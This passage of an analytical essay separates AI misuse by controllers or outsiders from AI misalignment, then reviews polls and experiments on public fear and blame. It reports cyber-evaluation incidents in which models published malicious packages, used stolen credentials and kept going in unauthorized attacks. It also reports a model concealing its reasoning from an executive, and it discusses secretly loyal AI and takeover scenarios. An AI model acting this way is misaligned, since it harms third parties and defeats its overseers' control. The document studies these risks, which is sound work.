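It isn't always clear what "intended" means. Someone in the thread asked whether the developers had to seek the outcome or merely foresee it. A commenter gave the example of a war in which two countries each deploy AI to win, and the systems between them kill everyone. The generals wanted victory and accepted some deaths, but neither side wanted extinction. Krueger answered that intentions are perhaps best thought of as "incomplete specifications". The generals had asked for victory without settling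 everything they would refuse to sacrifice for it. The commenter agreed that "accident versus misuse" is a bad dichotomy for risks of this size, but still thought that the line between intended and unintended behavior was "pretty solid", and that an AI seeking power and killing everyone is clearly unintended.

I think the disagreement arises because the question of what goal the system pursued sounds like the question of how much blame its makers deserve. Criminal law has long graded blame by whether people cause harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. A developer can be reckless about misalignment, so calling a disaster misalignment doesn't clear anyone of blame. The commenters' test also has a gap, because it covers only developers. If a president turned a company's robots against parliament without the company's consent, the test would put his coup in the same class as a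 mutiny by the robots.

### Four hard cases

Asking about both goals and orders does better than asking about the developers' intentions, but some cases still strain it.

| Case | Whose goal does the harm serve? | Would it stop on the controller's order? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with a secret loyalty to a chief executive | The executive's | On his order, but not on the board's |
| A would-be dictator whose AI escapes control | The dictator's, and later no person's | At first, but not later |
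| An agent that commits crimes to reach its owner's lawful goal | The owner's, by means the owner did not choose | Often, if someone notices in time |
| People with ambition and an AI with only capability | Those people's | Yes, if they control the AI |

Filan suggested to Davidson that a secretly loyal AI is basically the same thing as a deceptively misaligned one. He found this somewhat reassuring, because an executive who built such an AI ought to worry that it was deceiving him too, and even a one-in-twenty chance of that might deter him from a coup. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the executive could have much better tests than any outside auditor, and his AI might be able to cheat only on the tests he had trained it to pass. But Davidson conceded that a plotter would want to spread his AI faster than he otherwise would, so an executive who already feared misalignment might hesitate.

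The executive is to blame whether the board or the executive counts as the controller. A planted loyalty also leaves evidence that an accidental goal would not. Davidson told AXRP that a company planting a loyalty would have to worry about training data records, employees running their own tests, and someone examining a stored copy of the model five years later.

A model can also favor its boss when nobody has deliberately made it do so. In one trial that So and Imas describe, a model noted in its reasoning that ending a research program would secure the chief executive's bonus, and that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It then advised him to end the program and mentioned neither point. So and Imas caution that comparing the reasoning with the advice can't establish why they differ. The advice served the executive's interests, but he had not misused the model. Accusing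 him of misuse would require evidence that he had asked for the bias, or had noticed it and kept it.

**The dictator whose AI escapes.** Davidson also considered a president who wrongly believes he has made a robot army loyal to him. Davidson thinks the coup would still go ahead, and the president would then lay the groundwork for an AI takeover. One of Krueger's commenters would class a failed dictator like this under accidents, because what you wanted from an AI doesn't matter if you can't get it. But this president did get the coup he wanted, and limits on his command of the army could have prevented both the coup and the takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats misuse and misalignment as mechanisms that can coexist and still be told apart, which fits this case well.

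Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's distinction between static and dynamic alignment helps to explain the sequence. A system is *statically* aligned with someone if its goals match that person's current goals, and *dynamically* aligned if its goals will keep matching as that person's goals change. Static alignment might be enough for a coup carried out in one night, but ruling for twenty years would require something closer to dynamic alignment.

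In a harder version, the AI meant all along to use the president as a figurehead, and it maneuvers him into every order he gives. Outsiders couldn't tell who was in charge, and the president might not be able to either. Ngo's idea of a coalition describes this case better than the older categories do.

An AI given a lawful goal may commit crimes to reach it, and something like this has already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they were online. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, and fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security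 company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic had set a legitimate goal and saw no evidence of a model pursuing one of its own. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it admitted that the line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack, adding signs that the systems were real, but the model's behavior didn't meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behavior misalignment, specifically recklessness and reasoning biased toward continuing the task.

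The faulty connection can't be the whole explanation, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions online.

It makes more sense for a definition of misalignment to count the limits people want on an AI's methods as part of what they want from it, because a definition that considers only the system's final goal would miss all this. The evidence on obeying orders is somewhat more encouraging. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. The people who wrote the original instructions had failed to state which systems were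 off limits. An owner who sets a lawful target and deliberately avoids asking how the agent reaches it would deserve more of the blame.

**Human ambition, AI capability.** This case is easier to classify than it looks, because people choose the goal and the AI stops when they do. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, likewise chose its goal. Such cases are awkward mainly for Ngo, whose argument begins with AI systems becoming agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. It adds that showing how much AI contributes requires comparing what the user can do with and without it. The result will be very different for a lone criminal than for a government that already has an army.

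### Whom to blame, whom to restrain and what to build

A court trying the people behind a coup has to establish who chose it. It can't use "a misaligned coalition" as a verdict, although that may be the best description anyone has while the coup is happening. Preventing a coup raises the same question, because it requires deciding whom to restrain. Davidson suggests separating teams inside an AI company, so that whoever trains a model cannot see the code that tests it and teach the model to pass. This restrains people, so it makes most sense if the threat comes from people.

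The distinction is weaker for technical defenses, even between controllers and outsiders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone who steals a model's weights is effectively in its designers' position and can retrain it. The thief has no more authority than before, but a defense that relies on controlling access to the model has already failed.

Anthropic's incidents also provide some of the best evidence for Ngo's view. The company ships its public models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop customers from using them for cyberattacks. It found that the classifiers on one of those models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it first reported, even though no customer was involved, so a defense against misuse would have worked against misalignment. But Anthropic had left such safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and a chief executive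 planning a coup could leave them off too.

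## Surveys: which of the two the public fears

When pollsters make Americans choose, more of them are concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. But pollsters seldom ask which people respondents have in mind, so the results can't show whether the public is thinking of terrorists or of presidents and chief executives. Questions about "human control" or human extinction are even less helpful, because people who fear different things can give the same answer.

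### Humans or AI agents

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on September 30, asked the most direct question. Respondents chose whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

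A 19-point gap is too wide to be chance in any national poll of ordinary size. It is more striking because the release came after several public warnings about rogue AI agents, which presumably raised the figure for agents if they affected the answers at all.

Many of the 52% must also fear rogue AI. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 33% named agents as the greater concern, so at least 40% of Americans have this fear but did not choose agents.

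Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summed up the result by saying Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The figures show that more Americans lean that way, but not how strongly. Someone who finds both prospects terrifying, and human misuse slightly worse, counts the same as someone who has never thought about AI agents.

The wording may also have led more respondents to choose humans. "Autonomous AI agents" is a technology industry term, less familiar than the word "human", and some respondents may have taken it to mean software that books flights.

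A bigger difficulty is that the word "humans" covers both a hacker who steals the command codes for a robot army and a president who already has them. The result doesn't show how many of the 52% were thinking of each.

The poll's question about trust in the leaders of AI companies doesn't settle this. In the poll, 74% of Americans have little or no trust in these leaders, and only 3% trust them a lot. The totals imply that at least 26% of Americans both distrust the leaders and chose humans as the greater concern. But people can distrust an executive without expecting him to seize power. They may think he is careless, which is a reason to fear that he'll lose control of his AI. At least 7% of Americans distrust the leaders and chose agents as the greater concern.

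CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, found a similar result. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried about harm from the way people would use the models. Respondents could report both worries, so the order in Quinnipiac's results isn't just a product of forcing people to choose. Like Quinnipiac's question, though, the CBS survey doesn't distinguish misuse by a terrorist from misuse by a president.

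### What people think AI companies want

The closest thing to a question about controllers is one that CBS News (2026) put to 2,064 adults in May. It asked whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes:

| Purpose | Yes |
|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
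| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

More people thought the companies wanted power than thought they wanted to make life easier. Large majorities of Democrats (83%), independents (77%) and Republicans (75%) thought the companies wanted power.

This is good evidence that Americans suspect the motives of the people who control AI. It is weaker evidence that they fear controller misuse, because "more power" could mean a larger market share, which a company can want without planning to dominate anyone. Respondents could also say yes to every item, and many probably did, since all four drew at least 68%.

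Opinion about the government was far more partisan. Overall, 67% doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, but 52% of Republicans expected that it would, compared with 20% of Democrats. With a Republican in the White House, many people were probably judging the president along with the policy. A poll question that groups companies and governments together as "the people in charge of AI" would mix distrust that both parties share with distrust that depends heavily on who won the last election.

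Something similar may affect questions that seem to be about the technology. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University, 2026) draws on surveys that include a measure of confidence in AI "to act in the public interest". This wording treats AI as if it were an official with duties, and a person who trusts the software but not its owner has no obvious way to answer. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expressed such confidence, and attitudes toward AI have since shifted along party lines. AI itself has no party, so some respondents may have been judging the people behind it.

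### Human control, but by whom?

In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. Around half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

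The question did not specify which humans, so it could cover different worries, as two of the reporters' interviews show. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the president was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". In the longer version of the story that appeared as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody".

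The story doesn't report how either of them answered the question about human control, but both could easily have called it extremely important while wanting different things. Giving each company's chief executive a reliable off switch would help prevent Theusch's robots, but it wouldn't address Stewart's complaint, because the companies could still do as they liked.

The question's wording also makes keeping control the government's job. Someone who fears that the government will misuse AI must either endorse that arrangement or appear not to care about human control. The poll's 8 in 10 is therefore best read as broad rejection of AI that nobody can direct. It doesn't show support for any particular person directing AI, so a politician who cites it in support of a law that strengthens the government's hold on AI is claiming more than the respondents said.

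Concern about human control also looks weaker when people have to weigh it against another worry. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes research in which voters were asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned toward the economy. This doesn't conflict with the AP-NORC result, because almost everyone can agree that human control matters a great deal while most people worry more about their jobs.

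### Extinction and harm without a culprit

Pollsters often ask about the worst outcome and leave out the cause. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, though only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. "Because of AI" could cover an AI system killing everyone for its own ends, a terrorist using AI to design a virus, or two governments blundering into a war fought by their machines.

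Other polls give much higher numbers for what sounds like the same fear. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents in a September poll warned of a moderate risk, and 73% in a Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions' different thresholds, since it takes much less to be concerned about a possible threat than to think extinction likely. Comparing these figures by date therefore doesn't show that the fear nearly tripled over the summer.

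Questions about human survival are also a poor way to measure fear of controllers. A dictator needs people to rule, and most plausible seizures of power with AI would leave nearly everyone alive. A respondent could expect a chief executive to rule the country permanently with a robot army and still truthfully say that AI doesn't threaten human survival. These questions may therefore understate fear of controller misuse, even though they seem to cover every disaster.

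The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about harm more generally. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. This wording could include harm caused by a dictator using AI, but it doesn't distinguish that from harm caused by a terrorist or a runaway system. Because the question specifies a lack of proper safeguards, people who agree may be expressing a view about safeguards as much as a forecast about AI.

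Survey questions sometimes mention both risks in the same sentence. Before asking people about regulation, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told them that calls for regulation had come from concern that AI programs "might unintentionally cause harm or be misused". That is fair background and easy for a layperson to follow, but if a respondent then supports a rule, researchers cannot tell from the answer which of the two dangers the rule is supposed to prevent.

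Broad support for regulation has the same ambiguity. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. "Independent" suggests respondents don't want the companies assessing their own safety, but a standard could cover the software's behavior and not the executives'.

Some surveys measure how bad people expect AI's effects to be, but not whom they would hold responsible. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what Americans expect AI to do to 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a good effect than a bad one. Personal privacy and data security fared worst, with 69% expecting harm and 6% a benefit. A hacker, a company, a government or an AI agent could be to blame for that harm, and the fear of each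 calls for a different law.

### Sixteen concerns compared

A study from the website Clearer Thinking comes closer to separating the culprits. As Travis M., in *Study Report*, explains, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns in October 2025 on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came top and the suffering of AI systems came last, well behind everything else. Six of the concerns bear on who is in control:

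| Rank | Concern | Who does the harm, as the study defines it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Scammers, but also companies that send highly personalized marketing |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | "Regimes or powerful entities" |
| 5 | Concentration of power | People, companies or governments that monopolize advanced AI |
| 6 | "Slaughterbots" | Weapons that kill without meaningful human oversight |
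| 7 | Ceding control to AIs | No one in particular, as people hand over more decisions |
| 13 | Superintelligence | An AI that gains the power to shape civilization |

This seems to answer the question that Quinnipiac left open. People worry about outsiders and controllers to a similar degree, and less about AI that escapes human control. Part of this pattern is well supported. Scams and authoritarian control are among the top three concerns, whose confidence intervals (the ranges within which the true averages probably lie) overlap with that of only one of the other thirteen. So participants did rate authoritarian control above superintelligence.

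The order lower in the ranking is much less certain. Many neighboring concerns have overlapping intervals, so concentration of power may have ranked two places above ceding control to AIs only by chance.

Participants may also have been ranking harms by whether they were already happening, rather than by who causes them. Scammers already clone the voices of people's children, and the study's longer descriptions mention a man whom Chinese facial recognition picked out in a stadium crowd, but superintelligence does not exist yet. If participants gave higher scores to harms that were already happening, authoritarian control would score higher than superintelligence even if they thought a runaway AI would be far worse than a tyrant. To rule this out, a study would have to compare human and AI culprits who do the same harm at about the same time.

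The item on superintelligence has its own problem, because some participants read a description that mixed the two risks. All participants read a short definition in which the AI itself gains power. About half, 203 of them, also read a longer description containing two different stories. In the first, a single person controls a superintelligence, or a swarm of them, and might be able to control the entire world. In the second, described as "perhaps even scarier", nobody can control a superintelligence at all, and one told to make money might take over every resource on the planet. Anyone in this group who chose "extremely concerned" could have been reacting to a person controlling a superintelligence, to a superintelligence nobody controls, or to both.

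This probably didn't change the ranking much, since the longer descriptions raised concern across the 16 items by only 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But it makes the item unsuitable for measuring fear of misalignment alone. The item on autonomous weapons has the same fault to a lesser degree, because somebody usually launches a drone even when nobody oversees it.

People who were anxious about one concern tended to be anxious about the rest. A single statistical factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, so a participant's rating of one typically predicts a little under a quarter of the variation in another.

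People can worry about AI in general and still tell the two risks apart, so the factor doesn't prove that the public confuses them. A person who dislikes the whole AI industry may have one good reason to fear tyrants and another to fear runaway machines. Some people also tend to pick high numbers on any scale, and this alone would make all the answers rise and fall together. But the factor does show that when a large percentage of people say they worry about "AI acting on its own", many of them may simply be worried about AI.

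Political views made little difference to most of the ratings. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination, but the study found no notable association between conservatism and concern about authoritarian control, concentration of power or superintelligence. That is encouraging for anyone who wants bipartisan rules against both dangers. However, the sample came from an online recruitment platform, and about three-quarters of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. The study is therefore a better guide to how concerns relate than to how common they are nationally.

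### Does knowing more about AI change the fear?

There is little sign so far that people who know more about AI answer differently, as we would expect if the public were confusing the two dangers out of ignorance. In the Clearer Thinking study, self-described knowledge had no detectable relation to overall concern. Only ten participants called themselves experts, so the study can't show what real experts think.

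The Future of Life Institute tested what people knew about AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. Just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer knew what it could do to prevent a shutdown. High scorers were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to build AI at expert level or beyond. This suggests that knowledge can make people more cautious, at least about the most advanced systems, though people who already worry about AI may also read more about it.

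In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% among Americans in general, so people can evidently find AI useful, expect good things from it and still worry about it.

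None of this evidence compares experts' and the public's views on which danger is greater. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite can't fill that gap, because the researchers estimated the probability of power-seeking AI, while Quinnipiac's respondents compared two concerns. Both groups would have to answer the same question, with outsiders and controllers listed separately.

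All the polls described here are also American, so their ranking may not hold elsewhere. People who live under an authoritarian government may have stronger reasons to fear whoever controls the AI, and may be less free to tell a pollster so.

### What each kind of question can show

A *forced choice*, like Quinnipiac's, ranks people's concerns, which is useful when a government has limited money and attention, but the ranking depends on the alternatives offered. AI beyond human control comes second to human wrongdoers in one poll and second to economic disruption in another. Neither result shows that people consider it unimportant. Offering "both equally" as an answer would help, though it also lets people who haven't thought about the question avoid deciding.

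A *rating scale* lets people say they are very worried about several things at once, as most Americans are. Its weakness is that a person's general level of worry affects all their answers. A simple correction is to have the same people rate both dangers, then subtract one rating from the other for each person. Someone who rates tyrants 4 and runaway AI 3 would then count the same as someone who rates them 2 and 1, since both fear tyrants one point more.

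Individual answers can also be less steady than the averages. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of the same people twice, about four months apart, the share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between each person's two answers was only 0.64, so a fair number must have changed their minds. A pollster who wants to know whether someone firmly fears the people controlling AI more than AI itself should ask that person more than once.

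Open-ended questions show what people think of before a pollster offers them a list. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reported that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. The main reason they gave in their own words was that AI gives inaccurate information. A chatbot's wrong answer is an ordinary accident, which involves neither a person misusing AI nor an AI acting on its own. When people tell other pollsters that AI is dangerous, many of them may therefore be thinking of a tool that gets facts wrong, and may consider a takeover only when somebody mentions it.

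An answer to an open-ended question can still be ambiguous. If someone writes "it will control us", "it" could mean the software or the people who own it. The best remedy is to ask a follow-up question, because a researcher who codes the answer later can only guess.

### A question with three culprits

A better question would list outsiders, controllers and AI itself separately, and have each of them do the same harm. It could read:

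> Some people worry that advanced AI could lead to serious harm to millions of people. This could mean killing them, or taking away their freedom or their right to choose their government. Which of these worries you most?
>
> - Criminals, terrorists or hackers use AI to cause this harm.
> - The people in charge of powerful AI systems, such as company heads or government leaders, use those systems to cause this harm.
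> - AI systems cause this harm on their own, and the people in charge cannot stop them.
> - These worry me about equally.
> - None of these worries me.
> - Don't know.

The pollster should vary the order of the first three answers. The introduction mentions freedom as well as death, so that a bloodless seizure of power counts. It leaves out the terms "human control" and "misuse" because either can obscure whether the person using AI is a terrorist or a president.

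Pollsters should ask people who choose the second answer whether they mainly have in mind a company, their own government or a foreign government. One reason is the partisan split over government in the May CBS News poll. Another is that a foreign government in command of its own AI is a controller, but many Americans would probably group it with terrorists. Domestic laws can also restrain an American president far more easily than a foreign leader.

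If Quinnipiac's 52% split evenly between outsiders and controllers, each would get 26%, compared with 33% for AI itself. A newspaper could then truthfully print that Americans fear AI itself most, even though a majority still feared people more. Pollsters should therefore publish the combined figure for the two human culprits next to the separate ones. They would also need a large sample, because a survey with the size and weighting of Annenberg's (1,320 people) could reliably detect a gap between outsiders and controllers only if it were about seven points or more.

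If respondents also rated all three dangers, half the sample before the choice and half after it, the ratings would show whether people who choose one danger are indifferent to the others. A separate item should cover power that becomes concentrated without anyone planning it, because the second answer requires intent. Respondents who say that AI should stay under human control could then say which people should have that control and who should be able to overrule them, a question the AP-NORC poll did not include.

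The answers would also show how the public might react to the restrictions on access that Barak discusses. Those restrictions would probably reassure people who fear terrorists and alarm people who fear governments and companies.

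## Experiments: how the way a risk is presented changes opinion

Researchers need experiments to learn whether a particular account of AI changes people's minds, because surveys only show what people fear. Experiments so far suggest that warning people about one danger doesn't make them care less about others, and that people blame whoever decided on the harm. None appears to have compared how people respond to a takeover by people who control AI and a takeover by AI itself.

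### Does one fear crowd out another?

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this by randomly assigning people to read different news headlines. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

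The experiment ran three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans, then 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain, then 4,800 more Americans. The existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

Existential headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Only the second study gave the critics any support, as readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such drop.

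These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that any new fear must displace an old one. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature has time for only a few bills.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also don't show whether fear of rogue AI crowds out fear of the people in charge. They compared distant, speculative harms with present, documented ones. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses, which have various culprits and sometimes none. A president's AI-enabled coup would be about as speculative as an AI takeover, so it doesn't belong with the immediate harms. It also falls outside the existential narrative they tested, which was about AI that escapes human control.

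There is also reason to expect these two fears to crowd each other out more, because their remedies can conflict. For example, people who favor a government monopoly on advanced AI may start to play down the danger of a government misusing it.

### Which messages make people act?

Campaigners want to know which warnings lead people to do something. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that harms close to home work better than extinction. They asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each:

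- Jobs scored highest on average.
- Children also scored well, and its three messages varied least.
- Weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Inequality and mental health did poorly.
- Existential risk came last.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in its results the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a subject. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average.

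A more serious limitation is that this method only ranks messages against one another, without a control group, so it can't show whether any particular message would make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. The four authors work for organizations engaged in advocacy and communication (the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations), and they say openly that they want to mobilize the public. That is no reason to dismiss the ranking, but their advice to campaigners goes well beyond what it shows.

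A larger experiment, this one with a control group, gives reason for doubt. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing.

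The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. But it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a Change.org petition, which the optimistic and balanced statements lowered by about 3 points. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effect on demand for intervention had disappeared.

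A warning about jobs can change what people want from government without getting them to do anything about it. The experiment doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues, because it didn't test a message about extinction, which might have been even less effective. The politician's promise may also have reassured readers that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

Real incidents may persuade people more than any choice of theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members recorded their reactions to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. The August script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious reports that this script had a "sizable persuasive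 effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

This wasn't a randomized comparison. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and gives no figures for the effect. I am more interested in the list of future dangers that the incident made plausible, which included both AI threatening humans by itself and humans using AI to gain control over others. An escaped model is good evidence for the first danger but hardly any for the second. If the story made both more believable, then listeners took evidence about one danger as evidence about the other, though the script strongly encouraged them to do so.

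### Who gets the blame?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments that come closest to separating the two risks. The researchers told British and American participants about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions, then rated how much each party was to blame from 0 to 100.

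| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and hacked banks to pay for it | 49 | 73 |

People can evidently distinguish misuse from misalignment when a story makes clear who decided on the crime. But they barely distinguished between an AI that chose criminal means to achieve its user's innocent goal and one that wanted power for itself. Even when the AI wanted power for itself, the user received a blame score of 49 for a crime he had neither ordered nor wanted.

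Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles. When an AI told a person to hack banks and the person did it, participants gave the person 87 and the AI 57. This suggests that if an AI maneuvered a president into ordering a coup, the public would mostly blame the president.

Another experiment added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the company had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. Compared with the earlier experiment, they held the user less responsible but judged the AI about the same. A news story about a reckless company might therefore lead readers to blame a criminal somewhat less, while barely changing how much they blame the AI.

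That last comparison is less reliable than the results in the table because it compares participants from two different experiments. Those in the developer experiment were on average more than eight years older, and participants were not randomly assigned to the story they read. All these studies concern ordinary users. None includes a controller who uses AI to gain power or asks participants which laws they would support.

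The grammar of a story might also affect opinion. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students one of two accounts of a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. In one account, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot, which a company had designed.

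Petersen and Almor conclude that the first wording shifted responsibility from the company to the AI. But the AI's average responsibility was almost identical with both wordings, at 49.9 out of 100 with the first and 49.1 with the second. The company's average was higher with the first wording, at 72.1 against 69.3, which is the opposite of the reported effect. The effects appear only in a statistical model that accounts for how much experience students said they had with AI. For example, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story presented it as an agent.

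An earlier experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, also found that people gave an AI more responsibility when the story described it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. It is therefore plausible that describing AI as the actor shifts responsibility toward it, but a headline with "AI" as its subject would not necessarily clear a company of blame. In the chatbot study, students held the company more responsible than the AI under both wordings.

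### Naming the powerful

British research comes closer to asking about the people who control AI, because it asks about billionaires. In *UK Compass*, a report based on a survey of 2,774 adults in December 2025, 63.5% preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1% preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth. Most supporters of both the Greens and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, chose the first option. The report recommends presenting AI regulation in these terms. It also tested five policy messages and found that the strongest named a specific actor, a consequence and a remedy.

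This is promising but isn't yet evidence that naming a culprit builds support for AI rules. Everyone answered the same question about billionaires, and the question as quoted doesn't mention AI. The five messages also differed in subject, not only in whether they named anyone. To test this, an experiment would have to randomly vary whether the argument for a single proposed law mentioned a billionaire.

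Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied who would regulate AI rather than who or what was to blame for the harm. In a *conjoint experiment*, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. Proposals for regulation by governments also beat those for regulation by technology firms, but by only about a quarter as much.

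People clearly preferred government regulation to regulation by technology firms for AI in policing and warfare, but not for AI in the workplace. Police forces and armies are part of the government, so people were in effect choosing to have the controller regulate itself, which should worry anyone concerned about controller misuse. But they had only these two options, so we don't know how many would have preferred a court or an independent watchdog.

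### The missing experiment

Two other studies have designs that miss the distinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about technology or an article about blocking malicious use of AI. The article served as the neutral baseline, so the study treated reading about misuse as receiving no warning. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) has mock jurors assess the fault of a victim, a user and a third party that combines the AI system with the company deploying it. Combining them makes sense in a lawsuit, where only the company can pay, but jurors then can't blame them separately.

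A direct test would keep the harm the same and change only the culprit. Four groups could read this story, each with a different ending:

> In 2035, armed drones and robots surround a country's parliament and detain its members. By morning the elected government has fallen, and the new rulers cancel all future elections. Investigators later establish that …
>
> - the president ordered the attack.
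> - the head of the company that built the machines ordered the attack.
> - a criminal gang ordered the attack, using stolen command codes.
> - nobody ordered the attack. The AI system directing the machines was pursuing a goal of its own and ignored commands to stop.

For the last group, "the new rulers cancel" would become "the AI system blocks". A fifth group would read an article of the same length about AI that describes no danger. The country and the president's party should remain unnamed so that party loyalty doesn't affect the answers. The researchers should first test the stories on other people and revise them until all four seem about equally plausible. Otherwise, a weak reaction to the rogue AI might only mean that readers didn't find that story believable.

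Everyone would then rate their concern about each culprit, including those they hadn't read about. If people who read about the president became less worried about rogue AI than the fifth group, that would be crowding out. They would also say how strongly they supported four rules:

| Rule | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| A court must approve any use of armed AI systems inside the country | Misuse by the government |
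| No company head may change a military AI system without independent approval | Misuse by the company |
| Developers must protect command codes against theft | Misuse by outsiders |
| Inspectors must test AI systems for goals their developers did not intend | Misalignment |

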